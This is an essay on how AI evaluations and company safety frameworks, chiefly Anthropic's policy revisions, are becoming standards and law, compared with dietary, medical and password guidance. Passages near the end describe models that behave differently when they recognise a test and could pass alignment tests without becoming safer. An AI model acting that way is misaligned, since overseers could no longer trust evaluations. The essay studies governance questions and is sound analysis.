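More than 100 researchers and practitioners set out what credible outside testing requires in a September open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Even an unused right of veto is incompatible with full editorial control. They also want companies to let evaluators disclose disagreements with one another and with company staff. This last condition may matter more for standards than the others, because a single published score hides the kind of disagreement that METR's November review made public.

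### How tests acquire the authority of standards

Test results influence many people who never see these arguments. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, argues that policymakers and companies increasingly talk about AI evaluations as if they were formal standards. Many of these evaluations have not been through the consensus process that gives a formal standard its authority. Companies often design the tests for the models they sell, and use the results in advertising and as evidence for or against regulation.

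The essay's other main concern is that AI researchers who write tests of fairness or privacy make decisions that would otherwise belong to specialists in civil rights or data protection, or to elected politicians. A numerical score makes those decisions hard to see. Abdu and Jacobs point out that in June 2025 the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made evaluations central to its work.

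AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, partly fits their description. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) introduced version 1.0 in *AILUMINATE* as the first comprehensive "industry-standard" benchmark of its kind. It uses prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. A group of AI models marks the answers, and people check a small share of the marks. The chatbot then gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, which non-experts are meant to be able to use.

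MLCommons, the industry and academic association behind AILuminate, sought consensus, so comparing AILuminate with a standard is fairer than it would be for a test that one company writes about its own product. Its working group was open to anyone. Most participants were researchers and engineers, though contributors also included a Stanford laboratory that works on mental health. Many other contributors worked for companies that make or sell AI, such as Google, Meta and Nvidia.

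Ghosh and colleagues write that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety", and that version 1.0 tests only one prompt and one reply at a time, in American English. A chatbot could therefore score well on suicide and self-harm and still respond badly to a distressed person after two hours of conversation. A hospital manager comparing two products will see the grade "Excellent", but may never read the paper that explains what the test left out. Ghosh and colleagues also recommend that organisations set achievable targets by studying the best current systems. That is practical advice for a developer, but such targets are not evidence that those systems are safe.

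Governments have given the NAAIMES document a more official standing. It began with a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where network members and outside experts looked for points of agreement. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, reported in February that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including draft practices it had just released for public comment. The network finished the document in July, and that month it appeared on an official website as the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), addressed to organisations that test AI for governments and businesses. Draft American practices thus helped shape international guidance in about half a year.

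NAAIMES limited its guidance to tests that software can score automatically, and mostly to tests of capability. It left out how to interpret the results, how to test what a model tends to do, and how to run trials of people working with AI. These are the areas where anyone making a safety claim most needs guidance. The omission is defensible, since the network wrote down what its members could agree on and may cover the rest later. AISI had acknowledged in an earlier post, for instance, that there was no settled way to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than just the model inside it.

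The resulting official guidance, though, covers the parts of testing that are easiest to standardise. NAAIMES warns that automatic scoring can push testers to measure what a machine can mark instead of what they want to know. Blood cholesterol and other surrogate measures in medicine carry the same danger. The EU's code of practice already creates some legal demand for such guidance, because it calls for evaluations to be reproducible and for their results to hold outside the test. An auditor who needs to show that a test was sound may well cite NAAIMES, even for a conclusion about safety that it was never meant to support.

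### The need for comparable results

Evaluators can reasonably reply that without shared methods, nobody can learn much from the results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) makes this case for the network's document, arguing that agreement among the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare and so strengthen the science.

A model's score on a capability test can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing each task in a test on any given attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 20 percent. Another laboratory allows ten attempts and counts the task as complete if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, it will report about 89 percent. A regulator with a cutoff at 50 percent would clear the model based on the first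 report and restrict the same model based on the second.

Shared methods would also help researchers test the assumptions behind safety claims. For example, researchers need comparable scores for several models over several years to find out whether results on written biology tests predict success in the laboratory. If every company uses its own test and changes it with each release, researchers will never have enough data to tell.

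Standardized tests make results comparable, but not necessarily accurate. Ten laboratories that follow the same procedure can agree on a score and all be wrong about the danger, because they all use the same weak prompts or test the same model, which behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Their agreement may even discourage anyone from trying another procedure.

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators mark answers the same way when comparing models, but allows them to vary the prompts when they want to find out what each model can do, which could reduce this conflict. It also asks them to keep full records, including the model version, settings and discarded attempts. A standard based on these recommendations could make marking and record-keeping uniform early, since both are useful whichever theory of danger turns out to be right. It could leave testers free to find better ways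 to draw out a model's abilities, and it would not need to name a score that counts as safe.

According to AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute advises testers with little time or money to start by identifying which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. If a company can't name a result that would make it delay a release, its test may still be good research, but it is not part of the reason for releasing the model.

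## Company safety frameworks and their passage into law and industry standards

AI companies use safety frameworks to decide in advance which test results would change their plans. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and others followed. The European Union has since built frameworks into its code of practice, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on the same idea. These rules mostly require a company to have a framework and let the company decide what to put in it.

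### Capability levels, tests and safeguards

A company's safety framework specifies a dangerous level of capability, the tests for whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards the company must apply once a model has. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* points out that this approach uses capability as a proxy for risk.

The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain protections called ASL-3, which include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security measures against theft of the model.

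| Framework | Dangerous levels | Tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | A risk report every three to six months, and extra analysis for significantly more capable models | Keep up stated protections and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |
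| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Automated tests, with closer study by experts | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and for deceptive models | Early-warning tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level | An internal body must approve the safety argument before general release |

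OpenAI's 2025 framework replaced one from December 2023, which graded models after safeguards were in place. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model graded medium or below and continue developing one graded high. The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

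At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

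Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. It publishes a log of the changes and usually explains them.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer gaps between full rounds of tests, and a general argument for safety in place of tests fixed in advance | Frequent testing left too little time to test well, and fixed tests could miss new risks |
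| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities do not fall naturally into levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the main risks at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic's own plans separated from its recommendations for the industry | One company cannot keep the overall risk low by itself |
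| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely |

The 2024 changes seem mostly to reflect lessons from experience. In a review published with version 2.0, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The first version had required a sixfold safety margin, measured in computing power, between current models and a dangerous level, but Anthropic found that its methods could not estimate such a margin with confidence. Dropping a requirement that nobody knows how to meet reduces safety only a little, although it also removes a reason to find out how to meet it.

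The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since the danger it had in mind was large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, which does not require theft by an employee. But Anthropic narrowed the requirement eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model and had to meet that requirement.

Anthropic dropped another promise with less explanation. In its 2023 policy, it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the March 2025 version no longer included this commitment, although Anthropic still promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Keeping that promise will be more expensive if the company has not budgeted for a pause.

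Version 3.0 made the biggest changes to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It therefore lists its own commitments separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ considerably. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. It recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably have to withstand most operations by the world's best hacking organisations.

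Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. Anthropic has tried to address this with two conditional promises. If it clearly has the most capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level can make such an argument, it will match their overall standard or delay until it can. But a single competitor that keeps its safeguards secret could prevent the second promise from applying.

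The July 2026 revision shows how much can depend on a definition. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI-driven research doubles the rate of AI progress. If progress is normally ninefold a year, doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Now suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI doing research, and that AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what people would have achieved alone, since two years at threefold also give ninefold. Version 3.4 specifies that this does not count, because the threshold is meant to detect acceleration.

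The narrower definition is reasonable if the main fear is runaway acceleration. But once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic must also get an outside review whenever it removes important information from a public risk report, so a narrower definition can delay that requirement. Anthropic has limited this problem by letting its trust request a review at any time, and METR reviewed parts of the August 2026 report.

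### Whether the rewrite was a retreat

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives a mixed assessment of Anthropic's rewritten safety policy. GovAI values the new risk reports, though they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

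Anthropic replaced some firm promises with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it says are not hard commitments. Part of the original purpose of responsible scaling policies was to make companies work on safeguards urgently, according to *responsible scaling policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023. Public goals can also create that urgency. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic judged that it had succeeded in October 2026, almost three months early. The company set the goal and assessed its own work, but the result is specific enough for an outsider with access to check.

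On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this and other steps as voluntary moves towards principles that he wants in legislation. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. A company can evidently weaken its formal promises and still act cautiously, but nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on the pause beforehand, and the company can end it at any time.

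### From company policy to legal duty

Governments encouraged safety frameworks before requiring them. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies agreed to define thresholds at which risks would become unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar promises in late 2024.

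| Text | What it settles | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework with thresholds and safeguards | The thresholds and safeguards, and in practice whether to comply |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Cover four named risks and define levels of risk for them | Where most levels lie, and which safeguards are enough |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish a framework, follow it, and explain important changes within 30 days | The thresholds, tests and safeguards |
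| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents | Most of the technical content |

The EU code is the most specific of these. It covers four risks: loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs cannot omit manipulation because it finds the subject poorly understood, as Anthropic did with persuasion in its March 2025 policy. But the company still has to judge how much manipulation is unacceptable.

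Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes companies' promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to make them vague. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company once finished them three days late, which might have counted as a violation under SB 53. A company that promised to test "at appropriate intervals" could wait a year and argue that it had complied.

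Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a general sense, and the company addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. California may therefore enforce a different text from the one Anthropic uses to explain its ambitions. There are innocent reasons to keep the documents separate, since a single one written to satisfy several governments would be long and hard to follow.

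The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the flexibility of California's SB 53. The state trusts companies with much of the design because they have most of the technical knowledge, but it also requires disclosures that should help officials write better rules later. California must still decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be. Accepting a page of general principles would produce little evidence, while requiring a detailed list of tests could fix the methods of 2026 in place. The decision may matter well beyond California, because SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

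### Plans for an industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test frontier models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous. He based the proposal on FINRA, the organisation that American brokerage firms fund to write and enforce rules for their own industry. Hassabis expected AI companies to provide most of the new body's funding, because testing needs expensive computers and highly paid staff.

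OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

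The new authority would lack government oversight, a large departure from its model, FINRA. FINRA answers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it by law. It can fine or expel its members. The companies had wanted federal oversight of their own body, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, as Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Nobody has said what enforcement powers the new authority would have, and without any it would resemble a trade association with a testing programme.

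Its planned work includes standards for testing models independently before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Li Jia (2026), who summarised The Information's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, adds that the authority would specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. It would also write the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation. The group had not agreed whether to run tests itself or leave them to the US government's centre for AI standards. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round.

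Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for rules but disputes "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". He has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the three companies. The complaint has some substance, because an expensive test could keep a small competitor out of the market even if it did little to reduce danger.

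Britain has begun a similar effort through a public body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices AISI considers most urgent. AISI wants to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than impose requirements.

AISI has three years of experience in testing frontier models and does not sell any. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It may therefore hesitate to recommend a practice that every major developer dislikes. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of this power among the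 gaps in British law, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of a power to stop dangerous development or use.

### When company habits define adequate care

Leading companies could now shape the rules at several points. They write the first frameworks, and legislators borrow their structure. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they take account of standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the three leading companies write that consensus through their own authority, a developer that follows it can claim to be doing what careful companies do.

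Following industry practice would not always protect an AI company in court. In 1932 a US appeals court found two tugs unseaworthy after they lost their coal barges in a storm, because neither had a working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Judges could recognise the value of a radio fairly easily, but a judge deciding whether a company should have tested its model differently may have little to go on except what other companies do.

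Collman and colleagues argue that current practice is too weak to serve as such a benchmark. They published their criticism with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, but the views are their own. They examined five frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that all focused on risks the companies had already identified. None explained how the company would estimate its total risk, including from dangers it had not thought of, or how much risk it would accept.

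Suppose a company's safety framework lists five threats, and the company reduces the chance of catastrophe from each to 0.2 percent, while threats missing from the framework add another 2 percent. The total chance is about 3 percent. If the company eliminated all five listed threats, it could report complete success against its framework, but a 2 percent chance of catastrophe would remain.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numerical risk estimates, as operators in some mature industries do. This would make disagreements clearer, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of a danger that no one has imagined. An official limit on total risk might start as an honest guess and later acquire the authority of the old cholesterol limit. Companies could publish estimates with their reasoning without the numbers becoming a pass mark. Anthropic has since partly adopted this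 approach. Its risk reports must now include an overall assessment and explain why the benefits justify the risks, though its policy does not require a number for either.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) worry more about how weak practice comes to seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance while studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals on the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until the engineers who opposed the last launch in effect had to prove that it was unsafe. The managers who overruled them sincerely believed the shuttle would fly safely.

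Barkett and colleagues see similar conditions in AI companies, including pressure to release products, confidence based on earlier releases, and safety staff without the authority to stop a launch. They add that AI has no mature standard for judging whether a company's practice is deviant, so common practice becomes the baseline. They also compare company frameworks with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

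The comparison explains how a well-meaning company could become careless, but it is not evidence that AI companies have. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters and did not examine organisations that made similar compromises but avoided disaster. They acknowledge that their cases do not show how often such drift ends in failure. AI companies also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

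### Whether easy revision answers the worry

Defenders of company frameworks can reply that the companies understand the technology best and that a voluntary policy is easy to correct. Anthropic's 2023 policy supports their argument. It treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. A year later, the company concluded that the abilities it had described did not justify those safeguards. If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into law, developers might still be applying safeguards for the wrong reason and trying to prove a safety margin that nobody could measure. Anthropic replaced the policy after 13 months, much faster than US officials revised the cholesterol limit.

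AI companies' expertise is a good reason to let them propose tests and safeguards, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger the public should accept, because that is not a technical question and they profit from a permissive answer.

When rules are easy to revise, a company can also weaken a good one as quickly as it can correct a bad one. Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. Companies that are learning would revise their rules after new information about safety, while companies that are drifting would revise them after competitive events and make the language more permissive.

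Anthropic's record gives a mixed result. The 2024 revision followed a year of experience with tests, and the new powers for its trust in April 2026 made the policy stricter. But the company explicitly justified the February 2026 rewrite by citing competition, and the May 2025 exemption for insiders came just before a product release. The method would count the rewrite as drift even if Anthropic were correct that a lone pause makes the world less safe. It also relies partly on companies' own explanations of their decisions. A better test, which Barkett and colleagues propose as future work, would compare many companies' revisions with the dates of incidents, research findings and rivals' releases.

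For now, outsiders have little chance to influence a revision. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so people who object to a weaker promise may first see it after it has replaced the old one.

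## What makes early guidance hard to revise, and how far diet is a guide to AI

Anthropic's first safety policy and the 300-milligram limit on cholesterol both began as educated guesses, so weak initial evidence cannot explain why the cholesterol limit lasted so much longer. In the table, the revision lag ends when the official text changes, even if other rules still follow the old version.

| Case | Evidence at adoption | Surrogate measure | What came to depend on it | Revision lag so far | What brought change |
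|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on fat and cholesterol | Studies of groups, short feeding experiments, small trials | Blood cholesterol | Food labels, school meals, recipes | About 16 years for cholesterol | Large follow-up studies and a new expert review |
| Peanut avoidance | Expert reasoning and indirect evidence | None for peanut allergy itself | Booklets and the habits of parents and doctors | About two years from the LEAP trial to new US guidelines | Doubts among specialists, then the trial |
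| Low-fat milk in US schools | The *Dietary Guidelines* | Saturated fat in the meal | Menus and suppliers | Unclear, because the expert committee still backed the rule | An act of Congress |
| Computing-power thresholds | The size of the largest models in 2023 | Training operations | Laws in the EU, California and New York | About a year, counting from the sixfold efficiency estimate | Nothing yet |
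| EU harmonised standards | Expert consensus | Good management, in place of safe products | Presumption of conformity and later standards | None, since the first took effect in October 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Capability and alignment tests | Scores with little evidence linking them to harm | The scores | Release decisions and official testing guidance | Hard to date, because companies keep changing their tests | New models and outside reviews |
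| Company safety frameworks | Expert judgement | Capability levels, in place of risk | The EU code and US state laws | At most 13 months for Anthropic's first version | Experience with testing, and later competition |

The lags for AI are short partly because the rules are new. Guidance from 2023 cannot have been out of date for more than three years, so we can't conclude from these figures that AI rules are easier to revise.

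### Why guidance becomes hard to change

Other rules often copy or cite a number, and each must then be revised separately. The threshold of 10^26 training operations is still in use after the executive order that introduced it was revoked, because California and New York copied it into their own laws. The milk rule in US schools followed from the *Dietary Guidelines*, and supporters of whole milk needed an act of Congress to change it. The EU's harmonised standards will probably also become hard to revise, because legislators want standards for other products to build on them. By contrast, no other rule depended on the British peanut advice. Company frameworks fall somewhere in between, because California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks if they explain why.

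Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may also resist changing it, though the seven cases support this less than one might expect. School meals are the clearest example, but there the cost mainly discourages new requirements, and dropping the ban on whole milk was cheap. Developers can count their training operations at almost no cost, so the computing thresholds have required little investment, yet lawmakers still haven't changed them. Compliance costs may matter more for harmonised standards once companies have paid for audits and paperwork based on them, but it is too early to tell.

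If everyone follows the same advice, researchers have no comparison group. This happened most clearly with peanuts, and researchers had to look to Israel for infants who ate them. It was less of a problem for dietary fat, because many Americans ignored the advice and the Women's Health Initiative could still assign women to different diets. For company safety frameworks, the comparison would be weak even if some companies had no framework, because there are so few companies. If three of six developers adopt a practice and three of the six later have a serious accident, luck alone would put all three accidents at companies without the practice one time in 20.

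Institutions may also defend their past advice. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) warns that stubborn supporters of an entrenched practice can misinterpret or distort the evidence. The seven cases include few clear examples of this. One of the people who drew up the British peanut advice told a parliamentary committee that it rested on indirect evidence, and Anthropic published the faults it found in its own first policy. The cholesterol limit seems to have survived mostly because each committee started from the previous text. That can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, so it is probably more common than deliberate defence.

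Finally, people who read a precise number such as "300 milligrams" or "10^25 operations" do not see how unsure the people who chose it were. The EU called its threshold "initial", but companies still have to plan around it. This cause applies less to company frameworks, which mostly describe dangerous capabilities in words, and hardly at all to the first harmonised standard, which governs management. Precise numbers can also help anyone who wants to revise them, because researchers can estimate how far better training methods have weakened a threshold of 10^26, but could not do the same for a phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy".

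Seven cases are too few to say which cause matters most. The peanut advice, for instance, differed from the cholesterol limit in several ways, and any of them could explain its quicker reversal. The cases are also not a random sample, since people tend to study guidance that has attracted suspicion.

### Reversals in medicine

Medicine has a less selective record, because researchers have searched whole journals for practices that failed when tested. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (*A decade of reversal*, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice that doctors already used. In 146 of them (40 percent), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, which the researchers called a reversal. Another 138 confirmed that the practice was better, and 79 were inconclusive.

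The 40 percent figure can't be extended to all medical practices, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 practices are useless, and that researchers test 40 of those 100 but only 60 of the 900 that work. Then 40 percent of the tested practices would be useless, although the true share is 10 percent. Journal editors may also prefer surprising results. But some useless practices probably go untested because everybody trusts them, so the true share could also be higher than 40 percent.

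The share of reversals also varies a lot between reviews. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials, or 13 percent. Excluding the 1,373 trials of new practices, which cannot be reversals, raises the share to about 24 percent. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13 percent. Together, the reviews show only that reversals are fairly common among the practices that researchers choose to test.

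Some of the reversed practices had been in official guidelines. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe the long compression stockings that hospitals gave to stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. National stroke guidelines recommended them, although researchers had hardly tested them in people who had just had a stroke. A trial of about 2,500 such patients found clots in 10 percent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 percent of those who didn't. Harmful side effects occurred in 5 percent of those who wore them and 1 percent of those who didn't.

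These reviews are good evidence that later tests often contradict practices adopted before they were tested, and that diet is not unusual. They are weaker evidence about entrenchment, because they count contradicted practices without measuring how long doctors kept using them. Herrera-Perez and colleagues say, however, that doctors abandon such practices slowly and with resistance.

### Password rules

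The history of password advice is easier to trace, and it comes from a field closer to AI. For years, many employers and websites told people to include a capital letter, a number and a symbol in every password, and to change it regularly. Much of this advice came from the *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, which NIST, the US standards agency, first issued in 2004. Bill Burr, a NIST manager, wrote the appendix on passwords.

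The appendix measured password strength in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses an attacker should need. It counted 4 bits for the first character of a user-chosen password and 2 bits for each of the next seven, so an eight-character password had 18 bits. Requiring capital letters and symbols (a composition rule) added 6 bits, which means 64 times as many guesses.

NIST openly acknowledged that these numbers had little support. It based them on experiments in which people guessed the next letter of ordinary English text, and called the result "a very rough rule of thumb". It wanted data on real passwords, but system administrators were reluctant to share them. NIST even predicted in the appendix that people would put the capital letter at the start and the symbol at the end, which makes both easy to guess. It still set the bonus at exactly 6 bits, and organisations adopted the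 rule without NIST's caveats.

Reilly (2017), in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, writes that Burr's appendix also recommended changing passwords every 90 days. The 2006 version contains no such rule. In one of its worked examples, a system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses and makes users change their passwords every two years. NIST estimated that a system could safely allow about 65,000 wrong guesses at such a password, which would take an attacker 30 years at six a day. The appendix therefore gave no reason to change passwords every 90 days, or even every two years. Readers may have mistaken the example for advice and shortened the interval, or taken the 90 days from somewhere else.

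Better data became available when an attacker stole more than 32 million passwords from the company RockYou and posted them online. In 2010 Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, ran standard guessing attacks on samples of them. NIST's measure implied that the share of passwords guessed would rise in proportion to the number of guesses. It didn't, because many people choose the same few passwords and an attacker tries those first. People also met the rules in predictable ways, for example by adding "123" when a site required three digits. None of the stolen passwords came from corporate logins, where people may be more careful, but the results were strong evidence against the measure.

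The evidence against regular password changes appeared at about the same time. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2010 experiment in which researchers used people's old passwords to work out their new ones. They worked out 41 percent of the new passwords when they could make unlimited guesses on their own computers, and 17 percent when they had to guess through a login page.

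NIST reversed its advice in 2017, seven years after these studies, and said organisations should not impose composition rules or regular password changes. The new text largely followed British guidance from 2015, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London. Burr, by then retired, told the Wall Street Journal that year, "Much of what I did I now regret." The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong* reports that he had looked for data when he wrote the appendix but found none, and that he was under pressure to finish.

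The 2017 text's "should not" only discouraged the old rules. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibited them for any organisation that wants to conform, 15 years after the evidence appeared. Its supporting appendix, NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, explains that composition rules help less than people first thought, because someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!". But NIST has kept the 2004 guideline's advice to reject common passwords, and now requires it.

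Many organisations still apply the old password rules. Apthorpe and colleagues checked the published policies of 135 US and Canadian colleges and updated their data in May 2025. Of these colleges, 27 percent required everyone to change passwords regularly and 46 percent imposed composition rules on everyone. One college said it knew regular changes were no longer best practice but still required them, though less often than every 90 days.

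Other rules are part of what makes early guidance hard to revise. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security requirements for companies that handle payment cards, still lists changing passwords every 90 days as one way to comply when a password is the only protection. The alternative is to analyse account security continuously, which is probably harder for a small shop. Apthorpe and colleagues also cite German research in which some organisations kept regular password changes because their industries, such as finance, still required them.

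The evidence from ordinary websites is less clear. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) tested about 20,000 sites and found that 42.1 percent fitted the lowest level of NIST's 2004 guideline, while 30.8 percent fitted the 2017 recommendations. But a site can fit a guideline without its owner having read it, and only 15 percent of the sites required particular kinds of character. Many owners seem to have kept their software's default settings. The most common minimum length was five characters, and 85 percent of a sample of sites with that minimum used the shopping platform Shopify, whose default was five. If Shopify raised its default to eight, up to a third of all the sites could meet modern advice on length.

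### Where AI differs from diet

Diet is a fairly good guide to how a guess can become a rule that other people depend on, but a poorer guide to how quickly an AI rule will go wrong and how anyone would find out.

AI changes much faster than the human body, which mostly strengthens the worry about standardizing early. The body worked the same way in 2015 as in 1968, so the cholesterol limit was equally right or wrong throughout, and only the evidence changed. A computing threshold could be right when legislators adopt it and badly wrong two years later. A review every five years may be enough for dietary advice, but AI models would go through several generations in that time. The fast pace also has an advantage, because a developer can adopt a better test when it trains its next model, whereas a railway keeps its track for decades.

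An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas measuring a person's arteries doesn't improve them. This difference also strengthens the worry about standardizing too early, and it makes passwords a closer parallel than cholesterol. When systems began to require a symbol, people added an exclamation mark, which met the rule without making their passwords much harder to guess. Similarly, a model might learn to pass an official alignment test without becoming safer in ordinary use, and running the same test more often would not reveal the problem.

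The small number of leading AI companies makes mistakes harder to find but could make them easier to correct. Universities and governments can run diet trials without a food company's permission, whereas outside researchers overestimated the computation behind Anthropic's models until the company told them so. Password researchers also lacked data until hackers published it. Correcting mistakes may be easier in AI, however. When the peanut advice changed, thousands of doctors and millions of parents had to hear about it and believe it. If a few AI companies agreed that a test was useless, they could replace it within weeks, much as Shopify could change the rules on thousands of websites. They might not want to, especially if the better test was more likely to delay a release.

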